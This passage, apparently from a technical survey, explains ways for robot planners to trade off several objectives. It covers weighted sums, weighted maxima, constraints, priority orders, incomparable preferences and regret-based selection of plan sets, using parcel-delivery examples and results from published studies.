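Even when some set of weights would select the right plan, an engineer may have trouble finding it, partly because each weight depends on the units of its objective. With weights of 0.7 on minutes and 0.3 on disturbance, route A wins with the lowest score, 3.7. If a software update starts recording time in hours and nobody changes the weights, A scores about 3.01 and C about 0.42, so the robot switches to C, the ten-minute detour. To keep the original behaviour, the engineer would have to make the weight on time 60 times larger relative to the weight on disturbance.

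The mismatch can be much larger. A workshop problem from the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, describes an investor who cares equally about the variance of returns and trading costs. The variance may be around 0.01 and the costs around 10,000, so treating them equally requires weights that differ by a factor of a million.

Engineers often deal with this by normalising, or rescaling each objective to run from 0 for the best available value to 1 for the worst. This removes the units, but it makes the scale depend on which plans are available. In the parcel example, minutes and disturbance both run from 1 to 10. With weights of 0.6 on normalised time and 0.4 on normalised disturbance, A scores 0.40, B 0.56 and C 0.60, so the robot takes A.

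Suppose someone unlocks the garden gate, which opens a route that takes 28 minutes and disturbs nobody. Travel times now range from 1 to 28 minutes, and disturbance ranges from 0 to 10.

| Route | Minutes | Disturbance | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Garden | 28 | 0 | not available | 0.60 |

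The robot switches from A to C because the long garden route, which it doesn't take, stretched the time scale. A minute now counts as much as about 0.56 units of disturbance, down from 1.5, although the customer's preference has not changed. Scales fixed in advance would avoid this, but someone would have to choose them.

### Evenly spaced weights

To see the options, an engineer might try weights at regular intervals. In the parcel example, the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 give only two plans. The robot takes C for every weight below 0.5 and A for every weight above it, so gradually raising the weight has no effect until 0.5, where the trip drops from ten minutes to one.

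The spacing can be uneven even on a convex front with no gaps. For the objectives $\sqrt{x}$ and $(1 - \sqrt{x})^2$, the same eleven weights give:

| Weight on $f_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four highest weights all give the same plan, and $f_2$ barely changes across the four lowest. Most of the variation in $f_2$ happens at weights between 0.5 and 0.7, where the engineer has tried only one.

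Botros and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated car that had to trade a short path against a comfortable ride. Seven evenly spaced weights produced a set of similar trajectories and left a large gap in the front. In a version with three objectives, median regret was higher with ten evenly spaced weights (0.23) than with three weights that an algorithm had picked to cover the front (0.17).

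Duplicate plans are wasteful when each one takes a lot of computing. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment*, study fleets of delivery robots that should keep customers' waits short and stay out of a busy lobby. They note that evenly spaced weights can produce several policies that behave alike and miss other possible behaviours. In their example, the useful compromise is for the robots to cross the lobby just once and still deliver on time.

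### What a weight means

The weights in a weighted sum set an exchange rate between objectives. With weights of 0.7 on minutes and 0.3 on disturbance, the robot will accept up to 2.33 more units of disturbance to save a minute. The weights do not measure how important each objective is, so 0.7 does not mean that time accounts for 70% of the decision or that the chosen plan will be 70% of the way towards the fastest one.

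Equal weights can therefore surprise people. A customer who says time and quiet matter equally probably wants something like route B, but weights of 0.5 and 0.5 make A and C tie for best, so the robot takes one of the two most lopsided routes. In the example with square roots, equal weights give a compromise, but raising the weight on $f_1$ to 2/3 is enough to bring $f_1$ to its minimum, and raising it further has no effect.

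Market prices can supply the weights for some objectives, but others have no price. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view, where the designer may be unable to say what the view is worth. They argue that setting weights in such cases forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. The parcel customer may not know how many minutes a unit of disturbance is worth, but can probably say which of three robot routes they prefer.

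## Weighted maxima, constraints and rankings

A planner can select route B if it scores each plan by its largest weighted cost instead of the total. This rule is the weighted maximum, or Chebyshev scalarisation. The score for a plan $p$ is

$$J_{\max}(p) = \max_i \, w_i f_i(p) + \rho \sum_i f_i(p),$$

where $\rho$ is a very small positive number, and the planner looks for the lowest score. With both weights at 0.5, and ignoring $\rho$ for the moment, the three parcel routes score as follows.

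| Route | Weighted minutes | Weighted disturbance | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

B wins for any weight on minutes between 0.375 and 0.625.

The small sum breaks ties. Suppose another route also takes 6 minutes but has a disturbance of 5. The new route dominates B, but both have a largest weighted cost of 3. With $\rho = 0.01$, B scores 3.12 and the new route 3.11, so the planner chooses the new route.

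### Why it can reach every Pareto-optimal plan

If a Pareto-optimal plan $p^*$ has positive values on every objective, making each weight proportional to $1/f_i(p^*)$ makes all its weighted values equal. Another plan's largest weighted value can be no higher than that of $p^*$ only if its value on every objective is no higher than that of $p^*$. Such a plan must have exactly the same values as $p^*$, because otherwise it would dominate $p^*$. Every plan with different values therefore has a larger weighted maximum.

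If the set of plans is finite, one of those maxima is closest to that of $p^*$, and we can make $\rho$ small enough that the tie-breaking sum never closes the gap. (If $p^*$ has a value of zero on some objective, a very large weight on that objective also works.) With infinitely many plans there may be no smallest gap, so a fixed $\rho$ can exclude a few plans.

On the graph of minutes against disturbance, the points that score at most $c$ fill a rectangle with one corner at the origin. As $c$ increases, the rectangle grows until it touches a plan. With equal weights it is a square, which touches B when its sides are 6 long and would touch A and C only when they were 10 long. The rectangle's outer corner can reach into a gap that the straight line of a weighted sum can't enter.

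### Reachable plans and wrong weights

For any given plan in any one problem, some weights will select it, but the same weights may give a bad choice in the next problem. The customer who doesn't mind waiting up to ten minutes made choices in two buildings that no weighted sum could match. A weighted maximum with 0.4 on minutes and 0.6 on disturbance matches both, picking (9, 3) over (6, 8) in the first building and (11, 8) over (14, 3) in the second.

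In a third building, the plans are (9, 1) and (8, 5). Both arrive in time, so the customer prefers the quieter one, (9, 1), but the robot picks (8, 5). The robot would choose correctly only if the weight on disturbance were more than 1.8 times the weight on minutes. The second building requires a ratio below 1.75, so no weighted maximum chooses correctly in all three buildings.

A weighted maximum also depends almost entirely on the largest weighted cost. Suppose the robot can take route B at (6, 6) or a new route at (6.1, 1). With equal weights and a tiny $\rho$, B scores about 3 and the new route about 3.05. The robot takes B and causes five extra units of disturbance to save six seconds, which few customers would want.

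### Computing the best plan

A maximum is awkward for trajectory optimisers, because its gradient jumps whenever a different objective becomes the largest. Wilde and colleagues avoid this with a standard reformulation that adds one variable, $t$:

$$\min_{T,\,t} \; t + \rho \sum_i f_i(T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i f_i(T) \le t \ \text{ for every } i, \quad g(T) \le 0.$$

Here $T$ is the trajectory and $g$ is the robot's other constraints, such as speed limits. The optimiser lowers $t$ until it equals the largest weighted cost. If the other constraints are already non-convex, solving this problem is not fundamentally harder than optimising a weighted sum.

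The same reformulation fails on a network of corridors. A solver can find an ordinary shortest path by treating the use of each link as a number between 0 and 1, because at least one optimal solution uses each link either fully or not at all. The extra limits remove that property. In the parcel example, the solver could return half of A plus half of C, which no robot can drive, because it scores 2.75 and beats B.

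Wilde and colleagues prove that the network problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows such a method. One of those older problems asks whether a network has a path whose total on every objective is at most some limit $\alpha$. A fast planner for weighted maxima could answer this quickly by setting every weight to 1 and finding the path whose largest total is smallest. The answer is yes if that total is at most $\alpha$ and no otherwise.

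The problem is difficult because the search must remember more than one way of reaching each place. Suppose one path reaches a junction with costs (4, 1) and another with costs (1, 5), and both weights are 1. An ordinary shortest-path search would keep only the first, because its maximum is 4 rather than 5. But if the rest of the trip costs (5, 1), the totals are (9, 2) and (6, 6), so the discarded path is better, with a maximum of 6 rather than 9.

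Wilde and colleagues' search therefore keeps several paths per junction. It repeatedly extends the partial path with the lowest score, discards any path that another path to the same junction dominates, and stops when the lowest-scoring path ends at the goal. Discarding dominated paths is safe as long as extending two paths in the same way can't reverse their order on any objective. This holds for totals such as length and for worst-case values such as the closest approach to an obstacle, so the search can combine these two objectives, which OMPL can't do with its single stored number.

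In the worst case, the number of stored paths grows exponentially with the size of the map. A budgeted version stores at most $b$ paths per junction, which guarantees polynomial time but may miss the best plan. On a roadmap with 2,000 junctions and a budget of 50, it came within 0.1% of the best score. It took 250 times as long as an ordinary search on average, but still under 3 seconds. Adding an optimistic estimate of the remaining distance cut this to under half a second. With that estimate, a budget of 5 gave nearly optimal paths with almost no extra computation.

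### What the experiments found

Wilde and colleagues compared the two rules by drawing 200 random sets of weights for each and examining the resulting plans. The largest gap in the table is the greatest distance from any point on the Pareto front to the nearest plan found, with the objectives rescaled to a common range.

| Problem | Largest gap, sum | Largest gap, maximum | Distinct plans, sum | Distinct plans, maximum |
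|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple obstacles | 0.49 | 0.15 | 9 | 17 |
| Car on a three-lane road | 0.52 | 0.28 | 22 | 29 |
| Roadmap, total closeness to obstacles | 0.26 | 0.19 | 11 | 40 |
| Roadmap, closest approach | 0.42 | 0.20 | 6 | 10 |

The weighted maximum did better on every problem, but even with this method, 200 sets of weights produced at most 40 distinct plans. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable weights is still difficult. These results don't depend on their overstated proposition about non-convex objectives. Their experiments didn't involve human participants, so they can't show whether anyone would prefer the extra plans.

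Kalavadia and colleagues followed up with a faster approximate search. It starts with a rough path, removes a stretch, and reconnects the ends using a weighted-sum search with different weights. It repeats this many times, usually keeping changes that lower the weighted maximum. This often works because a good compromise for the whole path may consist of shorter stretches that a weighted-sum search can find individually.

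On a large maze with two objectives, the exact search took 41.4 seconds and the new one took 9.1, with an average error of 0.7%. In a simulated kitchen, a robot arm had to keep its path short, its hand low and its distance from the stove large. The exact search took 1,048 seconds on this task and the new one took 2.7, with an average error of about 1%. These tests were also simulations without human users.

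Kalavadia and colleagues also bound how much worse a plan can be when it is chosen by weighted sum instead of weighted maximum. With $n$ objectives and the same weights, the weighted-sum plan has a weighted maximum at most $n$ times the lowest possible. In the parcel example, which has two objectives, the ratio is 5 to 3, and the worst case is 2. Finding the weighted sum that comes closest to the weighted maximum is itself NP-hard.

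### Limits on all objectives but one

An engineer can avoid weights by minimising one objective and setting limits on the others. If the disturbance must not exceed 6, the fastest permitted route is B. The engineer can select any Pareto-optimal plan by setting the limits to that plan's values.

Limits suit cases with a real threshold, such as the capacity of a battery. Otherwise, a small change in a limit can abruptly change the robot's choice of route. Lowering the limit on disturbance from 6 to 5.9 makes the robot switch from B to C, which takes four minutes longer, and lowering it to 0.5 leaves no permitted route. Staying further below a limit also doesn't make a route preferable. With a limit of 8, the robot would prefer a route at (5.9, 8) to one at (6, 1).

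Limits also cause problems for planners that keep only one path to each place. Razzaq and colleagues describe a robot that must pass through a narrow gap, taking a short path while keeping its total exposure to an undesirable region under a limit. A standard planner keeps the shortest partial trajectory to the gap, even if it has used nearly all the permitted exposure, and discards longer ones with less exposure. It may then fail to find a plan that stays within the limit, even though one exists. Their planner instead keeps a set of partial trajectories that are within the limits and that no other dominates, and they prove that it eventually finds a nearly optimal plan if a sufficiently robust one exists.

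### Strict priority orders

People often describe their preferences as priorities, such as safety first, then speed, then quiet. A planner can follow such an order literally by minimising the first objective and using the second only to break ties.

When objectives take whole-number values, one score can represent a strict order of priority. The parcel routes never differ by more than 10 in disturbance, so a score of 11 times the minutes plus the disturbance always puts time first. Razzaq and colleagues prove that no score can do this for every possible pair of values when the objectives vary continuously. The score would need a separate interval for each possible time to distinguish the levels of disturbance, but there are uncountably many possible times and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line.

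The conclusion that scalarisation can't solve priority problems goes a little further than the theorem. The best plan under a priority order is Pareto-optimal, so in any single problem some weighted maximum selects it. But the engineer would have to know the plan's value on each objective to find the weights.

A more practical defect of strict priorities is that the second objective hardly ever matters, because two plans almost never score exactly the same on a continuous first objective. A robot that ranks travel time above noise will make any amount of noise to arrive a millisecond sooner.

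The obvious way to repair a strict ranking is to add tolerances. The planner keeps every plan within, say, half a minute of the fastest and picks the quietest of them. Razzaq and colleagues show that with two objectives the result stays close to the strict optimum, apart from the tolerance itself, but this guarantee fails with three. Suppose the objectives are minutes, disturbance and energy, in that order, with a tolerance of 0.5 on each of the first two, and the plans are (10, 5, 1) and (10.4, 2, 50). The first plan is the strict optimum because it is faster. But both plans are within the tolerance on minutes, and the second causes much less disturbance, so the planner chooses it and the robot uses 50 units of energy instead of 1. The method does not limit how much energy the chosen plan can use.

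A tolerance also makes the choice depend on plans the robot doesn't take. If plans are compared only on minutes and disturbance, the robot chooses (10.4, 2) over (10, 5). If a route at (9.8, 9) opens, the cut-off drops from 10.5 to 10.3 minutes, which rules out (10.4, 2), and the robot switches to (10, 5).

### Target levels and soft constraints

A person may find it easier to name acceptable levels than weights or priorities. If the planner looks for the plan closest to the target, a modest target can lead it to choose a worse plan. With a target of 7 minutes and a disturbance of 7, it would choose a route at (7, 7) over B at (6, 6), although B is better on both. Choosing the closest plan is right only for someone who wants an exact amount, like the gardener who needs five litres of water. In other cases the planner can minimise the largest weighted difference $w_i(f_i - t_i)$ between each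 objective and its target $t_i$, counting anything better than the target as negative. This selects B whether the target is (7, 7) or an unattainable (5, 3).

Engineers can also separate what the robot must do from what the user would like. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* sets a goal that every plan must reach, such as a laid table, and treats users' preferences as soft constraints. The planner tries to satisfy these constraints, but breaking one only incurs a penalty. The experiments cover preferences about whether cupboards and other storage should end up open or closed, how often the robot should open and close them, and in what order it should do the work.

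This separation stops the robot from skipping the task to please the user, but it doesn't settle conflicts between wishes. If all the cupboards start open, the robot can't fully satisfy a user who wants them closed and also wants it to touch them as little as possible. The system assumes that all the wishes are equally important and adds up their penalties, which amounts to a weighted sum with fixed, equal weights. The required part can also be wrong, since a robot that must pick up every toy will do so even if the last one is beside a sleeping baby.

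The system learns a user's three wishes from ten choices between pairs of simulated robot runs, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three are right. The best trained model was correct 72% of the time when simulated users were perfectly consistent, but the best result fell to 22% when they were as inconsistent as researchers often assume real people are.

### Outcomes a person cannot rank

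All the methods described so far assume that the person could compare any two plans. Kulkarni and Fu (2022) argue in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* that this may be false. There may be too many pairs to ask about, or the person may have no basis for comparing two outcomes, as in dilemmas about whose life to save.

Being unable to rank two outcomes differs from finding them equally good. If a family finds a quiet evening and a hot dinner equally good, they should prefer a slightly better dinner to the quiet evening, but if they can't compare the two, the improvement may not settle the choice. A single score can't represent this inability to compare, because any two numbers are either equal or ranked.

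A partial order can represent a person's preferences when they have compared only some of the options, because it can leave the other pairs unranked. In one of Kulkarni and Fu's examples, a cleaning robot can visit regions A, B and E. The user prefers B to A and E to A but has not compared B with E. Visiting a region is a temporal goal, meaning a goal about what happens over the course of a run, and one run can achieve several such goals.

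Before comparing two runs, the planner ignores any goal a run achieved if the same run also achieved one preferred to it. B is preferred to A, so a run that achieves both counts as achieving only B. The first run is better than the second if at least one of its remaining goals is preferred to one of the second's, and none of the second's is preferred to any of the first's. A run that reaches only B is therefore better than one that reaches only A, but a run that reaches only B and one that reaches only E are not ranked against each other.

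The rule oddly leaves a run that visits both B and E unranked against a run that visits only B. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024) uses a slightly different rule that, taken literally, ranks visiting only B above visiting both. A user can avoid the problem by listing "visit both B and E" as a separate, preferred goal, but would have to know to do so.

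### Improving without inventing a trade-off

When outcomes are uncertain, a planner also needs a way to tell whether the robot's prospects are improving. Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Incomplete Preferences over Reachability Objectives*, compare the goals the robot can guarantee, meaning achieve with probability one, from each point in a run. A later point is an improvement if one of the best goals the robot can guarantee there is preferred to one of the best it could guarantee before. It is a weakening if the reverse holds, and a single step can be both. The definition uses only comparisons the user has made, so exchanging one goal for another that the user hasn't ranked against it counts as neither.

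Their planner looks for strategies that never cause a weakening and that lead to an improvement, either with certainty or with some positive probability. It can find opportunities that a planner considering one goal at a time would miss. Suppose a robot can either clean the lobby with certainty or take a lift that opens at random on one of two upper floors. The user would rather have either upper floor cleaned than the lobby but hasn't compared the two floors. Cleaning the lobby is the only single goal the robot can guarantee, but taking the lift guarantees a result the user prefers.

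Kulkarni and Fu tested the method on a simulated robot that collects items on a five-by-five grid with slippery squares and a limited battery. At the start, the robot can't guarantee any particular item. If it goes north, it is certain to reach one of two items the user hasn't compared and then, after recharging, a better one. If it goes south, it might also make two improvements, but it could remain in a cell next to a slippery square until its battery runs out. The planner that requires certainty therefore sends the robot north, while the one that requires only a chance of improvement allows both directions. The robot could be sure of at least one improvement from 768 of the problem's states and had a chance of one from 926.

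The method considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Many people would give up a guaranteed modest result for a 99% chance of a much better one, but a robot using this method won't, because the remaining 1% would weaken the guarantee.

### Comparing probabilities

Rahmani and colleagues do take probabilities into account, extending their approach from *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022). Their example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden for its owner, Bob. Bob most wants the bee to pollinate tulips first and then another flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates only one kind of flower other than tulips, or none. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower, starting with a daisy or an orchid, both rank between these, but Bob can't compare them with each other.

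For each outcome, the planner computes the chance of getting that outcome or something Bob prefers to it. Bob's preferences give three such chances to maximise: the chance of the best outcome, of the best outcome or two kinds, and of the best outcome or tulips only. One policy is better than another if it dominates the other on these three chances. This turns the partial order into an ordinary multi-objective problem, which any planner that finds Pareto-optimal policies can solve.

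This comparison still builds in an attitude to risk that Bob never expressed. Suppose one policy gives the best outcome half the time and the worst otherwise, while another gives each of the two middle outcomes half the time. The first policy ranks higher because it has a greater chance of the best outcome and the policies tie on the other two chances. Rahmani and colleagues also consider a version that replaces the chance of the best outcome with the chance of avoiding the worst, and this version ranks the second policy higher. A third version includes both chances and leaves the two policies unranked.

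Many policies remain after the comparison, and the robot has to follow one of them. In the experiments, Rahmani and colleagues chose policies by putting weights on the chances and maximising the weighted sum. With equal weights, the bee's outcomes were:

| Bee's movement | Best | Two kinds | Tulips only | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 24% | 5% | 70% | 1% |
| Unreliable | 1% | 82% | 12% | 5% |

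The bee usually pollinated only tulips, but when its movement became unreliable, it usually pollinated two kinds of flower. Bob had never said how to choose between these outcomes, so the weights determined the choice.

Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, extend the approach to settings with an opponent who wants the opposite. Their planner gives rank 0 to every outcome that no other outcome beats, rank 1 to the unbeaten outcomes among the rest, and so on. It then looks for a strategy with the best guaranteed rank. An outcome with a lower rank is never worse by the person's comparisons, but it need not be better. For example, if the person prefers D to B and has compared E with neither, D and E get rank 0 and B gets rank 1, so the robot will favour E over B even though the person has never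 compared them.

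## Computing a set of plans for a person to choose from

When a person has never expressed how to make a trade-off, a planner can show them several good plans to choose from instead of settling the trade-off itself.

The person can then apply preferences that nobody has coded. A parcel customer who sees routes A, B and C drawn on a floor plan may reject A because it passes a cabinet of old china, even though the robot's formula includes only minutes and disturbance. This works only if the set contains a plan the person wants and the display shows why they would want it, which a table of minutes and disturbance would not have done here because it would have left out the cabinet.

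### Choosing weights with a bound on regret

Planning with many different weights produces a set of plans, but if the weights are evenly spaced, the set tends to contain near-duplicates and leave gaps. Botros and colleagues add one set of weights at a time, choosing the weights for which the existing plans might serve someone worst.

Let $s(w)$ be the best plan for weights $w$, and let $u(w)$ be its score. If a person's real weights are $w^*$ and the robot uses the plan for $w'$, the regret is

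$$r(w' \mid w^*) = w^* \cdot f(s(w')) - u(w^*).$$

The aim is to find a set of at most $K$ weights that makes the largest possible regret small, assuming each person gets the plan in the set that is best for them.

With two objectives, each plan's score is a straight line as a function of the weight. The best score $u$ is the lowest line at each weight, so it is a concave curve. It is never above the lines of the plans already found, and between any two points already known to be on it, it is never below the straight line joining them. The gap between these limits is an upper bound on the regret.

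Suppose the parcel robot's house also has a side passage, route D, which takes 4 minutes and has a disturbance of 4. Let $w$ be the weight on minutes. The algorithm first plans at $w = 1$ and $w = 0$ and finds routes A and C, which each score 1. At $w = 0.5$ both score 5.5, so someone with equal weights could lose at most 4.5 by choosing from these two routes. The algorithm therefore plans at $w = 0.5$ and finds D, which scores 4. The largest possible loss is now 1, at $w = 1/3$ and $w = 2/3$, so after three runs of the planner we know that nobody whose preference is a weighted sum can lose more than that by choosing from A, C and D.

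With more objectives, the algorithm divides the possible weights into regions and finds the largest gap in each by linear programming, which is fast. It runs the planner at the weights where the gap is largest overall, splits that region, and repeats. It can stop after a fixed number of plans or when the bound falls below a chosen level.

The bound applies only to people whose preferences are weighted sums. In the original house, with only routes A, B and C, planning at equal weights finds no new route, so the bound drops to zero and the algorithm stops without finding B. The customer who adds the squares of time and disturbance loses 29 by having only A and C. Botros and colleagues suggest that many of their results may extend to the weighted maximum, which can find plans like B.

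### How much the choice of weights matters

In *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems*, the 2024 journal version, Botros, Wilde and colleagues tested the method further on the simulated car that trades path length against comfort. They added the worst jolt and time in risky areas as third and fourth objectives. The table gives the maximum regret, averaged over random destinations.

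| Objectives | Plans | Uniform weights | Regret-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

With three or four objectives, eight or nine well-chosen plans beat more than 20 plans from uniform weights.

The original method assumes that the planner always finds the best plan for the weights it receives. It stopped improving after three rounds when the task was routing 20 robots between 20 places, which is too hard to solve exactly. A modified version, which compares each new plan with all earlier ones, kept improving. The modified version needed 7 plans to match what uniform weights achieved with 22 when the approximate planner was good. Uniform weights can be safer if the planner is very unreliable.

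A designer may also know that some weights are unlikely. For example, few passengers care only about comfort. Another version of the algorithm multiplies each region's bound by the probability that the person's weights lie there, so it places fewer plans in unlikely regions. With four objectives and 24 plans, this version's maximum regret, scaled by how likely the weights were, was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for the original algorithm and 0.49 for uniform weights.

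But the worst-case guarantee for this version is wrong. Its proof relies on the value at a point never exceeding the integral over the surrounding region, which is false when the region is small. Summing the multiplied bounds over all regions does give a valid limit on the average regret.

### Different plans for unknown preferences

Sometimes the planner doesn't even know which quantities matter to the person, so it has nothing to weight. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2011), in *Planning with Partial Preference Models*, propose finding plans that differ from one another, in the hope that one of them is close to what the person wants. They compare plans by their actions, by the states the robot passes through, or by their causal links, which record how one action makes a later one possible. If $A(p)$ is the set of actions in plan $p$, the distance between two plans is

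$$\delta(p, q) = 1 - \frac{|A(p) \cap A(q)|}{|A(p) \cup A(q)|}.$$

Suppose two plans for laying a table both fetch the plates and the forks, but one uses a trolley and the other carries everything by hand. They share two of their four distinct actions, so the distance between them is 0.5. The planner looks for $k$ plans in which every pair is at least $d$ apart.

This distance can miss differences that people care about. Two plans with the same actions in a different order have a distance of 0, even if the family wants the fruit served last. The distance can also count differences that nobody cares about, such as using the left gripper instead of the right.

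The argument for variety is that very different plans are less likely to be equally good for the person, so a varied set is more likely to include a favourite. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with five plans, of which two are the person's joint favourites, two are on the next level of preference and one is on the last. Two plans from the same level include a favourite 50% of the time, while two from different levels do so 75% of the time. But two plans picked at random from all five include a favourite 70% of the time, so variety adds little in this example.

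In tests on delivery problems, requiring each new plan to differ from the earlier ones produced sets of plans whose actions were, on average, about four times as varied as those from random search. Requiring larger differences produced fewer plans. In one problem, the planner could find eight plans at least 0.01 apart, five at least 0.2 apart, and only two at least 0.5 apart.

### Using a rough idea of the weights

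If the planner knows that the person cares about time and money but has only a rough idea of the weights, it can choose the set that gives the lowest cost on average. Nguyen and colleagues score a set of plans $P$ by

$$\int_0^1 h(w)\, \min_{p \in P}\big[\,w\,t_p + (1-w)\,c_p\,\big]\, dw,$$

where $t_p$ and $c_p$ are a plan's time and cost, and $h(w)$ describes how likely each weight is. This is the average cost to a person who picks the best plan in the set for their own weights. Their example has seven plans, of which five are Pareto-optimal.

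| Plan | Time | Cost | Weights on time for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 | Above 0.77 |
| 2 | 6 | 22 | None |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 0.67 to 0.77 |
| 5 | 10 | 12 | None |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | Below 0.67 |

If all weights are equally likely, offering only plan 7 gives an average score of 8.5. Adding plan 1 lowers the average to 7.36, and adding plan 3 as well lowers it only to 7.32. For people whose preferences are weighted sums, two plans are therefore almost as good as the full set. But someone who has to finish within 10 units of time and spend no more than 13 needs plan 5, which never improves the score of a set that already contains plans 1, 3 and 7.

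Planning for randomly drawn weights can waste a lot of computing, because every weight below 0.67 returns plan 7. A hybrid method starts with three random weights and then searches for plans that lower the average further. With all weights equally likely, it scored better than planning for ten random weights on 37 of 60 test problems. Both methods scored better than a planner that sought only variety on at least 56. These scores come from the formula above, which assumes that preferences are weighted sums, so they don't measure whether people would find a plan they liked.

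### Finding a plan in the set

In *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2017) tested four on-screen tools for choosing a robot's path across a map with buildings and enemies. A planner had already found paths that were Pareto-optimal on three objectives, which the tools called "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". With three of the tools, the map showed all these paths in grey and highlighted the one that best matched the user's current mix of objectives.

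With the palette, users mixed the objectives like paint by dragging coloured dabs together. The second tool had three sliders whose values always added up to 100, so moving one moved the others. The prism was a coloured triangle with one objective at each corner, and users pointed to the mixture they wanted. With the waypoints tool, users drew their own path by marking places on the map. Graphs showed how it compared with the best and worst available paths on each objective.

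To match a mixture $h$ to a path, the system rescales the path's values to run from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, giving a list $p$. It then picks the path with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\frac{h \cdot p}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert p \rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists have the same proportions.

The study had 24 participants, all but one of them university students. They watched a 19-minute tutorial and then followed written commands. One command, for example, was to hide the robot from the enemy and keep it away from buildings, no matter how long the path was. The palette, sliders and prism each reached at least 90% accuracy, with no significant differences between them. Drawing waypoints was less accurate and much slower. Participants found the palette easiest to use, followed by the sliders, the prism and the waypoints.

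The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy is measured as the cosine similarity between the commanded mixture and the chosen one. If the command is for equal amounts of two objectives and a participant chooses 70% and 30%, the score is 93%. A participant who left the tool at its starting point, an equal mixture of all three objectives, would score 82% on the same command.

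Because participants followed commands, the study tested whether they could carry out someone else's trade-off, not whether they could find their own. This may have put the waypoints tool at a disadvantage, since it is the only one of the four that lets a user choose a path the planner didn't offer. For example, a user might draw a path to keep the robot off a flower bed, but in this study that detour could only have lowered the participant's score.

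### How far a request must be relaxed

Cosine similarity can also mislead a robot that is already moving. Shaikh and Goodrich, in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), describe a robot whose user wants speed and only a little stealth. As it travels, enemies gradually move away from its path. The first three columns below follow their example. The last two give the cosine similarity and how far the user's request would have to be relaxed for the path to satisfy it.

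| Stage | Stealth | Speed | Cosine similarity | Relaxation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
| First update | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Second update | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Later | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 |

The path has become much stealthier and is almost as fast as before, but its proportions no longer match the request. If the robot replans whenever the similarity falls below 0.9, it will abandon a path that has improved. A household robot could make the same mistake when people leave a room on its route.

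Shaikh and Goodrich's alternative treats the request as a set of minimum levels $I_k$. A path with values $p_k$ satisfies the request, relaxed by margins $\varepsilon_k$, if

$$p_k \ge I_k - \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every objective } k.$$

In the experiments, each margin grows in steps of 15% of $I_k$. A path's rank therefore depends on the objective with the largest proportional shortfall from the request, much as a weighted maximum depends on the largest weighted cost. If the user asks for 0.8 on speed and 0.4 on stealth, a path at (0.6, 0.4) requires a 25% relaxation and a path at (0.8, 0.2) requires 50%, so the first ranks higher. The measure can't rank two paths that both satisfy the original request.

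Shaikh and Goodrich recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 47. On each of nine maps, participants ranked four paths by how well they matched a written instruction. The path that scored best on the measure had a median rank of 1 among participants on every map. The measure's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' average ranks and an average correlation of 0.71 with their individual rankings. Participants sometimes ordered the poorer paths differently. On one map, the paths that came third and fourth on the measure had average ranks of 3.7 and 2.55, the reverse of their order on the measure.

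This is reasonable evidence that the measure roughly follows how people rank paths. But the researchers picked paths that ranged from the measure's best to its worst, and translated the instructions into numbers themselves. Cosine similarity gave the same ranking on eight of the nine maps. The enemies didn't move, so the study didn't test the situation the measure was designed for.

### Letting the robot choose from the set

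Someone who uses a robot every day may not want to pick a plan each time. In *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference*, Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues (2024) let the user describe a preferred result once. The robot then computes its Pareto-optimal plans and chooses among them using active inference, a theory of action from neuroscience in which an agent acts to avoid surprising observations.

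The user gives a target $\mu_{\text{pr}}$ for the costs and a spread $\Sigma_{\text{pr}}$, which says how far from the target is acceptable. The robot has an estimated average cost $\mu_\pi$ and spread $\Sigma_\pi$ for each plan $\pi$. Leaving out a constant, it picks the plan with the lowest value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{pr}})^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{pr}}^{-1}(\mu_\pi - \mu_{\text{pr}}) + \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{pr}}^{-1}\Sigma_\pi\big)\Big] - \text{expected information gain}.$$

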